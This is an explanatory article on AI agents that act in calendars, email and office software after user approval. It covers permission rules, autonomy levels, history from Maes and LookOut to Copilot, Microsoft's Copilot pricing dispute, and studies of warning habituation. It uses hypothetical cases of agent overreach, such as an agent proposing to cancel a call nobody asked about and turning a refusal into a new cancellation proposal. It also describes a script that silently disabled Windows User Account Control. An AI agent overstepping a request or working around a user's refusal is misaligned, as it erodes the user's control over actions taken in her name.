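# AI agents in everyday software that act with the user's approval

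## What changes when software acts and the user approves

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out steps in other software. It can send a message, edit a file or change a calendar entry, whereas a chatbot only returns text. Companies have added agents to email programs, browsers, office suites and coding tools that people already use, and many of these agents wait for the user's approval before taking an action. An approval prompt shows the user one proposed action and lets her allow or deny it. This gives her a check on what the agent does in her name, but only to the extent that she looks at what she is approving.

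A user wants to move a meeting with a colleague from two o'clock to three. If she asks a chatbot how to do it, the chatbot tells her to open the event, change the start time, save, and send the guests an update. She then does these things herself. If she gives the task to an agent with access to her calendar, the agent finds the event, works out the change and shows her a box with the old time, the new time and two buttons. She clicks "Allow" and the agent moves the meeting.

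Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers the second arrangement for Google Calendar. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can create, update and delete events once the calendar is a connected app, a service the user has given the agent access to. By default, each action needs the user's explicit approval, unless she has chosen Auto mode. The same chat window can also serve as both chatbot and agent. Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* lists requests a user can make in the chat to reschedule an event.

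The most obvious difference is that the software carries out the step instead of the user. A user who moves a meeting to three on Thursday by hand sees that day's calendar and will probably notice that she already has a call then. If she just approves the change, she sees only what the approval box shows, which may not include the call.

The user can check a chatbot's written answer against the screen as she follows it. If it mentions a menu that does not exist, she finds out before anything has changed. An approval prompt describes an effect that has not happened yet, so she has to picture the calendar afterwards. She has to work out whether this is the right meeting with Jane, and whether the change applies to one Thursday or to the whole series.

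If a user ignores a chatbot's answer or an agent's approval prompt, nothing changes. But if she approves the prompt without reading it, the agent carries out the action even if it is wrong. When she reads a chatbot's answer carelessly, nothing changes until she acts on it.

Moving a meeting is close to a reversible action, one whose effects the user can easily undo. If the new time is wrong, she can move the meeting back. But by then Jane has received an update and may have rearranged her afternoon, and an agent partway through a longer task may already have taken further steps that depend on the wrong time.

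### From tool call to result

A language model only produces output such as text, so an agent also needs an application around the model to turn some of that output into operations. The application first gives the model a list of tools. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for doing this, each tool has a name, a description and a schema that defines what input it accepts. One of Google's calendar tools is update_event, and Google's *MCP Reference* gives an example of a request for it: moving a meeting with Jane back by an hour.

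When the user makes that request, the model issues a tool call, which is a structured request to run one operation. Here, the call contains the tool's name, the event's identifier and the details to change. Any field the call leaves out stays unchanged, according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*.

A model's request to change a calendar does not itself change the calendar. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own"; the application or Anthropic's servers run the operation. A developer can require the user's approval before the operation runs, but nothing in the technique forces them to. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes a ready-made loop that runs tools as soon as Claude calls them, and a developer who wants a human to approve calls has to write the loop by hand. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able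 to deny a call, but does not require it, and leaves the form of the interface to whoever builds the application.

An application that intercepts the call next checks it against rules. Anthropic documents the order of these checks for Claude Code, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer:

1. Hooks, which are small programs that inspect calls, can deny the call outright.
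2. A matching deny rule blocks it.
3. A matching ask rule sends it out for confirmation.
4. The current permission mode applies. In bypass mode, a setting in which the agent acts without approval prompts, Claude Code approves almost every call that gets this far.
5. A matching allow rule approves it.
6. Whatever remains goes to a function that the developer supplies, and here the application can put the question to the user.

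The order matters because an earlier step can decide the outcome. The software checks deny and ask rules before the mode, so they apply even in bypass mode. A broad deny rule also overrides a narrower allow rule, so a programmer who forbids all commands for Amazon's cloud service cannot then make an exception for one of them.

Anthropic notes that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. An instruction in the user's message, such as "check with me before you change anything", influences what the model attempts, but the application does not block any action because of it. Yan (2026) also distinguishes instructions in ordinary language from enforced boundaries in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

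If the rules leave the decision to the user, the prompt appears. In Anthropic's example from Claude Code, the agent needs approval to run a program's tests. The prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (npm test) and four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this kind; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no.

When the user approves an operation, the application runs it and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. If the user refuses and adds a comment, Claude Code passes the comment to the model as the reason and the work continues. In the main conversation, a refusal without a comment stops the turn. Applications also return errors from failed calls to the model, and under the Model Context Protocol they should do so to let it correct the call and try again. A user who refuses to let the agent move the meeting,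 and explains why, may next see a proposal to cancel it and create a new one.

### From suggestion to acting first

Asking the user to approve each action is one of several arrangements, which differ in how much the software does before the user has a say. The meeting with Jane could be set up under any of them.

| Arrangement | How it works | The meeting if the user pays no attention |
|---|---|---|
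| Suggestion | The software offers an option, and the user takes it or leaves it | Stays at two |
| Draft | The software prepares a message or change, and the user edits and sends it | Stays at two, with an unsent message to Jane |
| Approval of each action | The user allows or denies every proposed step | Stays at two until she clicks |
| Plan approval | The user consents once, before the work begins, to a described series of steps | Stays at two until she accepts the plan, then moves with no further question |
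| Standing rule | The user allows, forbids or asks to see a whole class of actions in advance | Depends on the rule |
| Automated review | A second model lets the action run, blocks it or passes it to the user | Moves, unless the second model intervenes |
| Acting first, reporting later | The software acts and notifies the user | Moves, and the notice sits unread |

Google Calendar's rescheduling feature is near the top of this range. If several guests decline a meeting, the organiser may see a banner suggesting another time, with a button labelled "Reschedule to" and the new date. Google (2026) announced the feature in January as a way to update the invitation with one click, so even here the organiser chooses the new time and makes the change in a single action.

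Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent studies the code and produces a plan before it changes anything substantial. Anthropic uses a looser form of consent when Claude works in a shared channel, where the user agrees to a task without having seen the steps. The first time a task needs one of the user's connected apps, a prompt appears. If the user chooses "Allow", Claude can use those apps as the task requires, but it still checks with the user before posting anything that looks sensitive.

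Yan points out that standing rules let the user decide in advance only when they are set to "allow" or "never". An "ask" rule returns each case to the user when it arises, so a person who sets every rule to "ask" is back to approving actions one at a time.

With automated review, a model checks the agent's actions instead of the user. In Claude's Auto mode, actions in a connected mailbox or calendar can run without a prompt unless the check flags them as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Automated review is the usual alternative for people who want fewer prompts. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and automated decisions they can hardly control.

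Automatic rescheduling in Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program, is at the far end of the range because the user approves a standing rule in advance and learns of each change afterwards. *Copilot can reschedule conflicting events in Outlook* (Foran, 2026) announced the feature in February. The user switches it on for a personal appointment or a meeting with one other person and can mark the days and times she would accept. If she later adds a conflicting event, Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, moves the original one to the nearest free time within those limits and puts a notice in a side pane. Microsoft says the other person in a meeting receives an ordinary update, as if the user had changed the time herself. That person therefore has no way of knowing that software made the change.

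These arrangements also differ in when the human oversees the agent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite a division of developers' oversight into control in advance, joint planning, monitoring during the work and review afterwards. An approval prompt interrupts the work at a point determined by the software.

### Where products differ

Products that ask the user to approve an agent's actions can give her very different amounts of control, depending largely on how much one approval covers. In Claude Code, a plain "yes" covers one command, while "don't ask again" can save a rule for every command with the same beginning, in all later sessions on that project. Approval of a file change lasts at most until the session ends. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a similar pair of options. "Allow once" approves the current action, while "Always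 allow", where available, covers supported future actions without repeated prompts.

Users can choose a setting for when approval prompts appear, but their organisation and the software's developer can also influence this. On business plans, the owners of an organisation's Claude account can set a tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and Anthropic says individual members cannot override these settings. In ChatGPT, a user can allow "low-risk actions", but OpenAI's system classifies which actions are low-risk. OpenAI says an action may need additional review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo, and gives sending an invitation, deleting a file and making a purchase as examples.

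What the approval prompt shows limits what even a careful user can catch. Under the Model Context Protocol, applications should show her a tool call's inputs before it runs, so that she can notice if private data is about to be sent out. Inputs help a programmer who can read a command, but they help much less when the call consists of a tool's name and an event number. Yan stresses that people without a technical background have to judge consequences such as spending, publishing or deleting, which tool names often do not express. As a safeguard, Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only where the prompt can display everything that the answer would allow.

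If users never open the settings, the defaults determine what an agent can do without asking. Copilot's rescheduling stays off until the user turns it on for an event. Claude asks before acting in a connected calendar until the user selects Auto mode. For unattended runs, Claude Code has a mode that automatically denies any action it would otherwise ask the user to approve.

Products also differ in what users can take back, whether an action or a permission. In Outlook, a user can move a rescheduled meeting again. In ChatGPT, a user can tighten a permission, but OpenAI warns that this does not disconnect the app or revoke access already granted. To do that, the user must disconnect the account.

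### Habituation, fatigue, complacency and bias

An approval prompt is most useful against overreach, which is when an agent goes beyond what the user asked for. Suppose the user asks the agent to move a meeting with Jane, and the agent moves it but then proposes to cancel a three o'clock call to make room. The prompt lets the user stop the cancellation, provided she reads the prompt. Four terms describe ways she may fail to read it.

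Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. After fifty identical approval prompts, a user barely notices the next one, whatever she thinks of the agent. Salerno and colleagues note that researchers have studied habituation in browser warnings and security dialogs. Approval fatigue is the state in which a user allows prompts without examining them after seeing many of them. Habituation can contribute to it, but so can weariness in a user who still notices every prompt and no longer wants to deal with it.

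Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it has usually worked. It can occur without any prompts, as when a user of Copilot's rescheduling stops opening the notification pane. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion over other evidence, even when the suggestion is wrong. It can occur on the first day of use. For example, a user sees a call at three o'clock in her calendar, but when the agent proposes the same time, she concludes that it must have taken the call into account.

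None of this makes every quick approval a failure. Checking costs time, and sometimes the time is worth more than the error it would prevent. Suppose that one proposed calendar change in a thousand is wrong and that a wrong one takes ten minutes to repair. Skipping the check then costs 0.6 seconds per prompt on average, less than it takes to read the box. If the same error rate applied to payments of several thousand pounds that nobody could recover, skipping the check would be reckless. (The numbers are invented, and a real user seldom knows the error rate.)

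Trust is well founded when it rests on evidence of how the agent performs at this kind of action, takes account of how much harm an error would do, and changes when the evidence does. Salerno and colleagues cite a related distinction from research on automation between appropriate reliance, misuse (leaning on a system too heavily) and disuse (rejecting help that would have been good). A complacent user may have started from the same good record as one whose trust is well founded, but she has stopped looking for evidence that would change her mind, or she trusts the agent with payments because it has handled calendar entries well.

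A user who has thought about a request and one who only wants to dismiss the box may both click "Allow" within a second, which can make them impossible to tell apart from the outside. The software generally responds only to the click. If a tired programmer picks "don't ask again" to get rid of a box, Claude Code saves the same rule as it would for a colleague who had considered the choice carefully.

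## Assistants in email and office software, from LookOut to Copilot

Long before language models, researchers were working out when an assistant should suggest an action and when it should carry it out. In *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described agents that helped with email and scheduling. She argued for "indirect management" over direct manipulation, the usual way of using a computer, in which the user starts every task and watches every event. *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes on the article, describes indirect management as a cooperative process in which either the person or the software can start an exchange.

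Maes's mail agent recorded what the user did with each message, such as filing, forwarding or deleting it, along with details like the sender and the subject. When a new message arrived, the agent looked up the most similar earlier ones and predicted that the user would do the same with it. It also calculated a confidence level, which was higher when the earlier messages closely resembled the new one and the user had handled them all the same way.

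The agent compared this confidence level with two thresholds that the user could set. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted on its own and kept a report of its actions. Between the two, it showed a suggestion and waited for the user to confirm. Below the lower "tell-me" threshold, it made no suggestion and kept recording.

As an invented example, suppose a user sets the thresholds at 50 and 90 per cent. A newsletter that she has nearly always filed unread might score 95, so the agent files it. A message about a project that she sometimes forwards might score 60, so the agent offers to forward it. A cautious user could set the do-it threshold so high that the agent never acts by itself.

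Maes thought that an agent with full authority from the first day would make the user feel she had lost control. If it started with suggestions, she could watch them improve and gradually hand over more. But a user might lower the threshold for every action, including deleting contracts, because the agent had filed newsletters well.

In a 1995 interview with Wired, now in Elon University's collection of predictions, Maes suspected that her mail agent would become a product within two years. She also foresaw a dispute about who is responsible when an agent buys something its user does not want. Some thirty years later, in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Rogers put that remark to her again.

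### LookOut and the choice between acting, asking and waiting

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research offered a way to set the thresholds. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a prototype that added automatic scheduling to Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment. It used a support vector machine, a statistical method that learns to sort examples into two groups. Horvitz's team first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

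Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user whether she wanted help, or went ahead. If it went ahead, it looked for a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment that the user could edit and save, much like what is now called a draft. If it could not find a definite time, it opened the relevant day, week or month instead of guessing.

Horvitz's team also studied when to offer help. They measured how long several users spent on a message before calling up the scheduling tool and found that longer messages needed a longer delay before the offer, up to a point. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a while, waiting longer when the user was more likely to want help. A patent application that Horvitz filed in April 1999 already distinguishes automatic actions from suggested actions that need the user's approval.

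The decision rule uses expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, given what is in the message. Each option has one utility (u) if she wants the action and another if she does not, on a scale from 0 to 1:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(nothing) = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

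EU(ask) = p × u(ask, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(ask, unwanted)

The software should choose the option with the highest expected utility. If it can only act or do nothing, there is a single threshold for p, the probability that the user wants the action. The software should act when p is greater than L / (L + B), where B is the benefit of acting when she wants the action and L is the loss from acting when she does not, both relative to doing nothing. The threshold rises with L, so the software has to be more certain when a mistake would be more harmful.

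Asking usually scores lower than acting if the user wants the action, because the question delays her, and higher if she doesn't, because she can refuse. This can produce two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. They correspond to Maes's "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds, but here they follow from costs and benefits.

Suppose Jane's message mentions lunch on Thursday, and the software could put it in the calendar. The utilities below are invented for illustration.

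| Option | If the user wants it | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The expected utility is p for acting, 1 − 0.7p for doing nothing, and 0.7 + 0.1p for asking. To maximize expected utility, the software should do nothing when p is below 0.375, ask when p is between 0.375 and about 0.78, and act when p is higher.

If the user starts to find the questions annoying, both utilities of asking drop by 0.2, and asking is worth only 0.5 + 0.1p.

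| p | Do nothing | Act | Ask | Ask, with annoyance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

Once annoyance is included, asking is never the best option. The software should do nothing when p is below about 0.59 and act when it is above. At 0.6 it would therefore add the lunch without asking, despite a 40 per cent chance that the user does not want it there. Without the annoyance penalty, it would have needed a probability of 0.78 to do that. In this example, any penalty above about 0.17 eliminates the questions.

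The thresholds also depend on the user's situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, so the software should be more certain before acting. If the user is in a hurry and wants the help, doing nothing does more harm, which lowers the threshold. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

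The rule does not account for a user who agrees without looking. In the example, asking about an unwanted action is worth 0.7 because the user says no. If she instead says yes to half the actions she does not want, and each mistake is worth 0, asking about an unwanted action is worth only 0.35. Asking is then the best option only when the probability that she wants the action is between about 0.57 and 0.64. If she approves more than about 59 per cent of unwanted actions, asking is never best. If she approves everything, asking only delays the action.

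A designer could account for this in the utilities only if he knew how often the user clicked without reading. Software that still used 0.7 would keep asking across the original range. If it also learned from the user's answers, it could count each careless "yes" as evidence that she wanted the action and raise its estimate of p the next time.

The rule also treats each decision separately, so it does not capture how forty earlier questions affect the answer to the next one. In addition, p is only the probability that the user wants this kind of help. She may well want lunch with Jane in her calendar, but not on the Thursday the software picked. Such an error mattered little in LookOut, where she could see and correct the appointment before saving it, but it matters more if the software also sends the invitation.

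### Why the Office Assistant failed

Microsoft had already released a cruder assistant to the public in Office 97. The Office Assistant was an animated character that offered help as people worked. The default character was a paperclip, usually known as Clippy. If someone typed "Dear" and a name at the top of a page, Clippy appeared, said they seemed to be writing a letter, and offered to help.

The research behind the Office Assistant was more careful than the product. Horvitz and colleagues built a prototype that estimated what a user needed from their recent actions, skill with the program and the words of any question they typed. In *The Lumiere Project* (1998), they explained that Microsoft had used only part of this work. The Assistant kept no lasting profile of the user and used fairly simple rules to decide when to offer a tip.

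By Horvitz's rule, many of those appearances were a mistake. Most people who type "Dear Jane" know how to write a letter, so the probability that they want help is low. They are also in the middle of a sentence, so an interruption is disruptive. Without a profile of the user, the software could not tell someone writing her first letter from a secretary who had written thousands. Horvitz's 1999 paper lists poor guesses about what users want, too little attention to benefits and drawbacks, and bad timing as common problems with agents. He does not name the Office Assistant, but the description fits it well.

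The Office Assistant's animated character also irritated people, although it is hard to say how much this contributed to the assistant's failure. LookOut could also appear as an animated character that spoke to the user, but this was only one of several modes, and the character left if the user did not respond. Microsoft demonstrated LookOut in a 1998 television commercial, according to the company's page for *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. LookOut never had nearly as many users as the Office Assistant, and nobody knows whether the Office Assistant's users would have liked it better.

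Microsoft turned the Office Assistant off by default in Office XP, released in 2001, and dropped it from Office 2007. The paperclip had mostly just annoyed people, since its offer to help with a letter changed nothing unless the user accepted. People learned to dismiss it without reading its offers. With an agent's approval prompt, clicking "Allow" is usually the quickest way back to work, so the same habit leads people to approve actions without reading what they are.

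### Suggestions in Gmail

Google's first widely used writing aids interrupted people far less, because they put suggestions where the user was about to type. Smart Reply, released in 2015 in Google's Inbox email app, offered three short answers below a message, such as "Sounds good" or "I can't make it". Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) reported in *Smart Reply* that it helped with 10 per cent of all replies sent from the mobile app.

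Smart Reply first used a model to decide whether a message suited a short answer, and it made suggestions for about 11 per cent of incoming messages. A second model then ranked possible answers from a fixed set. It tended to favour positive answers, so all three suggestions could mean yes. If the first two included a positive answer and no negative one, the system replaced the third with a negative one.

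This correction was useful because the feature made agreeing so easy. Of the suggestions people used, 45 per cent were in the first position, 35 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third. Users did not always pick the first one, but the figures don't measure how carefully they read the options.

Gmail's Smart Compose followed in 2018. It showed a possible continuation of the user's sentence in grey as she typed, and she could press Tab to accept it or keep typing to ignore it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) explain in *Gmail Smart Compose* that the system showed a suggestion only when the model's confidence was above a threshold. This threshold worked like Maes's "tell-me" threshold, but Smart Compose had no equivalent of the "do-it" threshold for acting without the user's approval.

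Google said in 2019 that Smart Compose was saving people from typing more than a billion characters a week. Gmail had about 1.5 billion users, so the average was less than one character per user a week. Many of them did not have the feature or wrote few emails, so regular users of Smart Compose must have saved far more. The total reflects the size of Gmail more than how much any one person relied on the suggestions.

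With both features, the user still pressed send. Choosing a suggestion only put text in a reply, which the user could change or delete, and reading a four-word suggestion took hardly longer than choosing it. Longer drafts and actions are harder to check, and Google's assistant Gemini can now also take actions in Gmail and Docs.

### Copilot inside Word, Excel and Outlook

Microsoft began selling Microsoft 365 Copilot to large organisations in November 2023, for $30 per user per month on top of their existing subscriptions. At first it mostly produced drafts. In Word, a user described what she wanted, Copilot wrote it, and she chose whether to keep the text, discard it or try again. In Outlook, it drafted replies for her to send.

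In September 2025 Microsoft introduced Agent Mode in Excel and Word, which let Copilot break a request into steps, change the file, check the result and make further changes, rather than offer a passage to insert. A user who asked for a sales forecast might get new sheets, formulas and charts in her workbook. Microsoft reported that the first version of Agent Mode in Excel completed 57.2 per cent of the tasks in SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet editing, compared with 71.3 per cent for people. Models have improved a great deal since then.

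An assistant that edits the file directly saves the user a good deal of copying and pasting, but she has to check more than the text in front of her. She can see a paragraph she is about to insert, whereas a wrong formula may be on a sheet she has not opened. She can usually undo the edit, though that does not help much once she has sent the workbook to a client.

Copilot has also moved beyond documents, as with the automatic rescheduling in Outlook described earlier. Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom* reports that by October 2026 Microsoft had combined four parts of Copilot (Chat, Cowork, Autopilot and Code) in what its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called its biggest Copilot update. Nadella also described a system called Perception that handles agents' identity, permissions and containment outside the AI model, a division of work that Claude Code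 also uses.

### How Copilot reached existing subscribers

Business customers had to buy Copilot, but Microsoft added it to its Personal and Family subscriptions for households and raised the price. The change took effect in Australia on 31 October 2024 and in the rest of the world in January 2025. In the United States, a Personal plan went from $6.99 to $9.99 a month, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft could lose 10% of global revenue over Copilot price hike* (2026). In Australia, a Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 a year, and a Family plan from A$139 to A$179.

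Existing subscribers could avoid the increase by moving to a "Classic" plan, which kept the old features and price but did not include Copilot. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in October 2025. In *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the regulator alleges that Microsoft gave about 2.7 million customers the misleading impression that they had to either accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel.

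The ACCC gives the example of a customer who bought a Personal plan in April 2024 with automatic renewal. In January 2025 Microsoft emailed her about the new AI features and the new price. It emailed again in April to say it would charge her A$159 unless she cancelled. Neither email mentioned the Classic plan. To find it, she would have had to open her account settings, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. She did nothing, and the plan renewed at the higher price.

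A customer who ignored these emails paid A$50 more, whereas ignoring an approval prompt costs nothing. If all 2.7 million customers had paid an extra A$40 to A$50, Microsoft would have collected A$108 million to A$135 million more in a year. This is a rough upper limit, since some customers would have cancelled or found the Classic plan.

Microsoft apologised about a week after the ACCC sued. Maruccia's *Microsoft apologizes for upselling Copilot bundles, offers refunds to millions of users* reports that the company said it "could have been clearer" about the plan without AI. Microsoft emailed almost three million Australians about the cheaper plans and offered to refund the difference to those who switched. It also admitted that its pricing had fallen short of its standards, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion*.

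Microsoft is nevertheless defending the case. According to the law firm Maddocks, the company points to a support article and a blog post from January 2025, which told subscribers they could switch to a Classic plan for a limited time. The ACCC's case concerns the two emails and an earlier blog post. The information may well have been available, as Microsoft says, but a customer who had just received an email with two options had little reason to search the company's blog for a third. The Federal Court had not decided the case by the end of July 2026, when Windows Latest still described penalties as possible.

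Regulators elsewhere have responded differently to much the same conduct. New Zealand's Commerce Commission declined to investigate a complaint, according to *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator* (Gelling, 2025). Italy opened a case in June 2026. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) followed in July and is examining whether customers had clear information before they renewed at £25 a year more. It has not decided whether Microsoft broke the law.

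In October 2026, a subscriber asked a Quebec court to authorise a class action against Microsoft. Droit-inc's *Action collective contre Microsoft* (2026) reports her claim that customers had to go through about ten cancellation steps before they saw the Classic plans, which later disappeared. She also says that Copilot is hard to turn off and that turning it off does not lower the price.

### Bundling and the figures for actual use

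People benefit when Copilot is added to programs they already use, because they do not have to find a new product, move their files or learn where everything is. Some will discover they like a feature they would never have bought. The regulators' complaint is about what customers knew when they renewed. The CMA says it strongly supports the adoption of AI but wants people to have clear information about which products they are paying for.

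Bundling can also keep people from trying anything else. In October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the regulator intervene in how the company does business. The CMA argues that Microsoft's commercial practices and the way its products work together encourage customers to take more of them, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *CMA consults on designating Microsoft with SMS under DMCC Act*. It also wants to examine whether rival AI providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms. Microsoft disagrees and says all its products, including Copilot, work alongside competing services, according to Dhar's *UK watchdog proposes tougher scrutiny of Microsoft software* (2026). The CMA has until February 2027 to decide.

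Because Microsoft bundles Copilot with Microsoft 365 subscriptions, the number of people who have it is a poor guide to how many wanted it. In October 2026 Microsoft emailed Family subscribers to say that everyone on their plan, up to six people, could now use Copilot. Previously only the account holder could, so a household could go from one person with Copilot to six without anyone asking for it. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft 365 Family/Premium* reports that the same email announced a cut in shared storage from six terabytes to two.

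Paid business seats are better evidence of choice, but the employer usually makes that choice. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, about one for every thirty of its more than 450 million business subscriptions. Mint reported that the number of customers with more than 50,000 seats grew eightfold in the year to September 2026. Neither figure measures how much employees use Copilot.

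Nadella said in October 2026 that Copilot's daily users had risen by nearly 50 per cent in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. The two figures are consistent, since four quarters of 50 per cent growth come to about five times the original number. But ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт* points out that he did not give the number of users. A daily user may only have asked a question in the chat, so the growth is weak evidence of how many people let Copilot edit their files or act for them.

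Spending on credits, which customers use to pay for some AI services by usage, is probably a closer measure of the work agents do. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the number of Copilot customers using credits grew by more than 75 per cent in the quarter to September. On GitHub, Microsoft's platform for programmers, the credits spent on agent features more than doubled.

Even spending will soon be a less reliable sign that companies have chosen to use agents. According to Millward, Microsoft plans to turn on usage-based billing by default for eligible services under its Copilot Business licences. Total spending will then include both companies that reviewed the setting and decided the agents were worth the money and companies that left it on because nobody checked.

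## How people stop reading security warnings and app permissions

People were dismissing security warnings and permission requests long before AI agents needed their approval. These dialogs work much like an agent's approval prompt, since they interrupt a task, mention a risk and let the user continue or stop. Researchers have studied them in laboratories, on people's own phones and in data from millions of browsers. Most of the studies found that people read less as they see more dialogs, but some warnings have stopped the great majority of the people who saw them.

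### User Account Control in Windows Vista

Windows Vista, which Microsoft released to the public in January 2007, made repeatedly approving actions part of everyday computing. On earlier versions of Windows, most people at home used administrator accounts, so any program they started could change the whole system. Vista's User Account Control gave programs limited rights, even when an administrator started them. If a program needed more, for example to install software, the screen dimmed and the user had to allow the action or cancel it.

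The Windows permission box was useful when an unknown program suddenly tried to change system files. But it also appeared when people changed ordinary settings, where it only made them confirm a choice they had just made. Apple made fun of it in a television advertisement in which a bodyguard made the man playing the PC approve every remark in a conversation.

In October 2008, Microsoft wrote on its Windows 7 development blog that home users with administrator accounts approved about nine in ten security prompts. Its engineers worried that people were answering out of habit. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether they were, because people had started most of the prompted actions themselves and "allow" was usually the right answer.

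In 2009, Windows 7 gave User Account Control four settings, from always asking for approval to never asking. By default, a prompt still appeared when a program tried to change the system, but no longer when the user changed most Windows settings herself. This removed many of the least informative prompts, but it required Windows to distinguish the user's actions from a program's. Testers of an early version showed that a short script could imitate keystrokes and turn off User Account Control without a prompt, because Windows treated the change as the user's own. Microsoft then required approval for that change.

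### What Android users read and understood

Before installing an app, users of early Android phones saw a single list of everything it would have access to, and they could accept the whole list or cancel. Android's designers chose this partly because they expected that people who saw frequent prompts would learn to click "OK" on anything.

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, found that most people also dismissed the single list. In their online survey of 308 Android users, 17.5 per cent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Because people tend to exaggerate how careful they are, the researchers also met 25 users in a coffee shop and asked them to install a coupon app on their own phones, without mentioning permissions. Once each participant had passed the page with the list, the researchers asked what had been on it.

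Of the 24 people whose behaviour could be classified, four had looked at the permissions. Ten knew that the page listed them but had not looked, and ten did not know the list was there. Three of the ten who knew about the list volunteered that they used to read it and had stopped. One woman said she had once worried about apps that wanted her location, but so many asked for it that she gradually stopped caring.

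People who did read Android's permission list often misunderstood it. Each person in the survey answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, though about half of the answers included at least one correct option. The layout caused some of the mistakes. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 32 per cent of respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card, almost as many as knew that it let the app place calls.

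In the interviews, Felt and colleagues asked people whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. To answer "no", a person had to know that sending messages required a separate permission and that this app did not have it. Android had more than a hundred permissions at the time, so even a participant who had done some Android programming got it wrong.

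Five of the 25 people could describe a specific time they had rejected an app because of its permissions. Two of those five did very badly at explaining what permissions meant, and one explained none correctly. Refusing a request is therefore no better proof than approving it that someone understood the question.

Felt and colleagues recommended describing risks instead of technical resources, and hiding permissions that could do little harm. They also suggested that a few knowledgeable users might protect everyone else by writing reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants read before installing the app. Later versions of Android moved many permission requests to when an app first needs them. This gives users some context but brings back the repeated interruptions that the original design was meant to avoid.

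### Measuring habituation over days and weeks

The Android interviews suggest that people stop reading as they gain experience, but they can't show it happening. Much of the earlier research had the same weakness. In a 2012 laboratory study, 81 per cent of participants ignored a download warning. Over half of those said afterwards that they ignored it because they saw warnings every day, but this may have been an excuse.

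A group of researchers, mostly at Brigham Young University, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, to measure habituation directly. The abstract of their first study, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, reports a dramatic drop in activity in the brain's visual processing centres after only the second exposure to a warning, and a further drop with each repetition.

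Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) designed warnings that look different each time they appear. They tested these on 25 people in a brain scanner, and then on 80 people using their own computers, with mouse movements as a sign of attention. *From Warning to Wallpaper* reports that people habituated less to the changing warnings in both experiments.

In a single-session experiment, people see far more warnings than usual and have no time to recover, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned 15 people at the same time of day for five days in a row. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others varied, appearing with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

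An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. The average fell from 9.1 per warning on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition of a warning reduced the count by about a quarter of a fixation. A night without warnings raised it by a little over a third of a fixation, which was less than people had lost during the day. Attention declined more slowly for the warnings that changed, but it did not recover more overnight.

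Looking at a warning for three seconds in a scanner is very different from deciding whether to obey it. For their second experiment, Vance and colleagues built an app store and told students that somebody else ran it. The students had to download and rank three apps a day on their own phones for 15 weekdays. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos. Before starting, the students had to pass a quiz on those four permissions.

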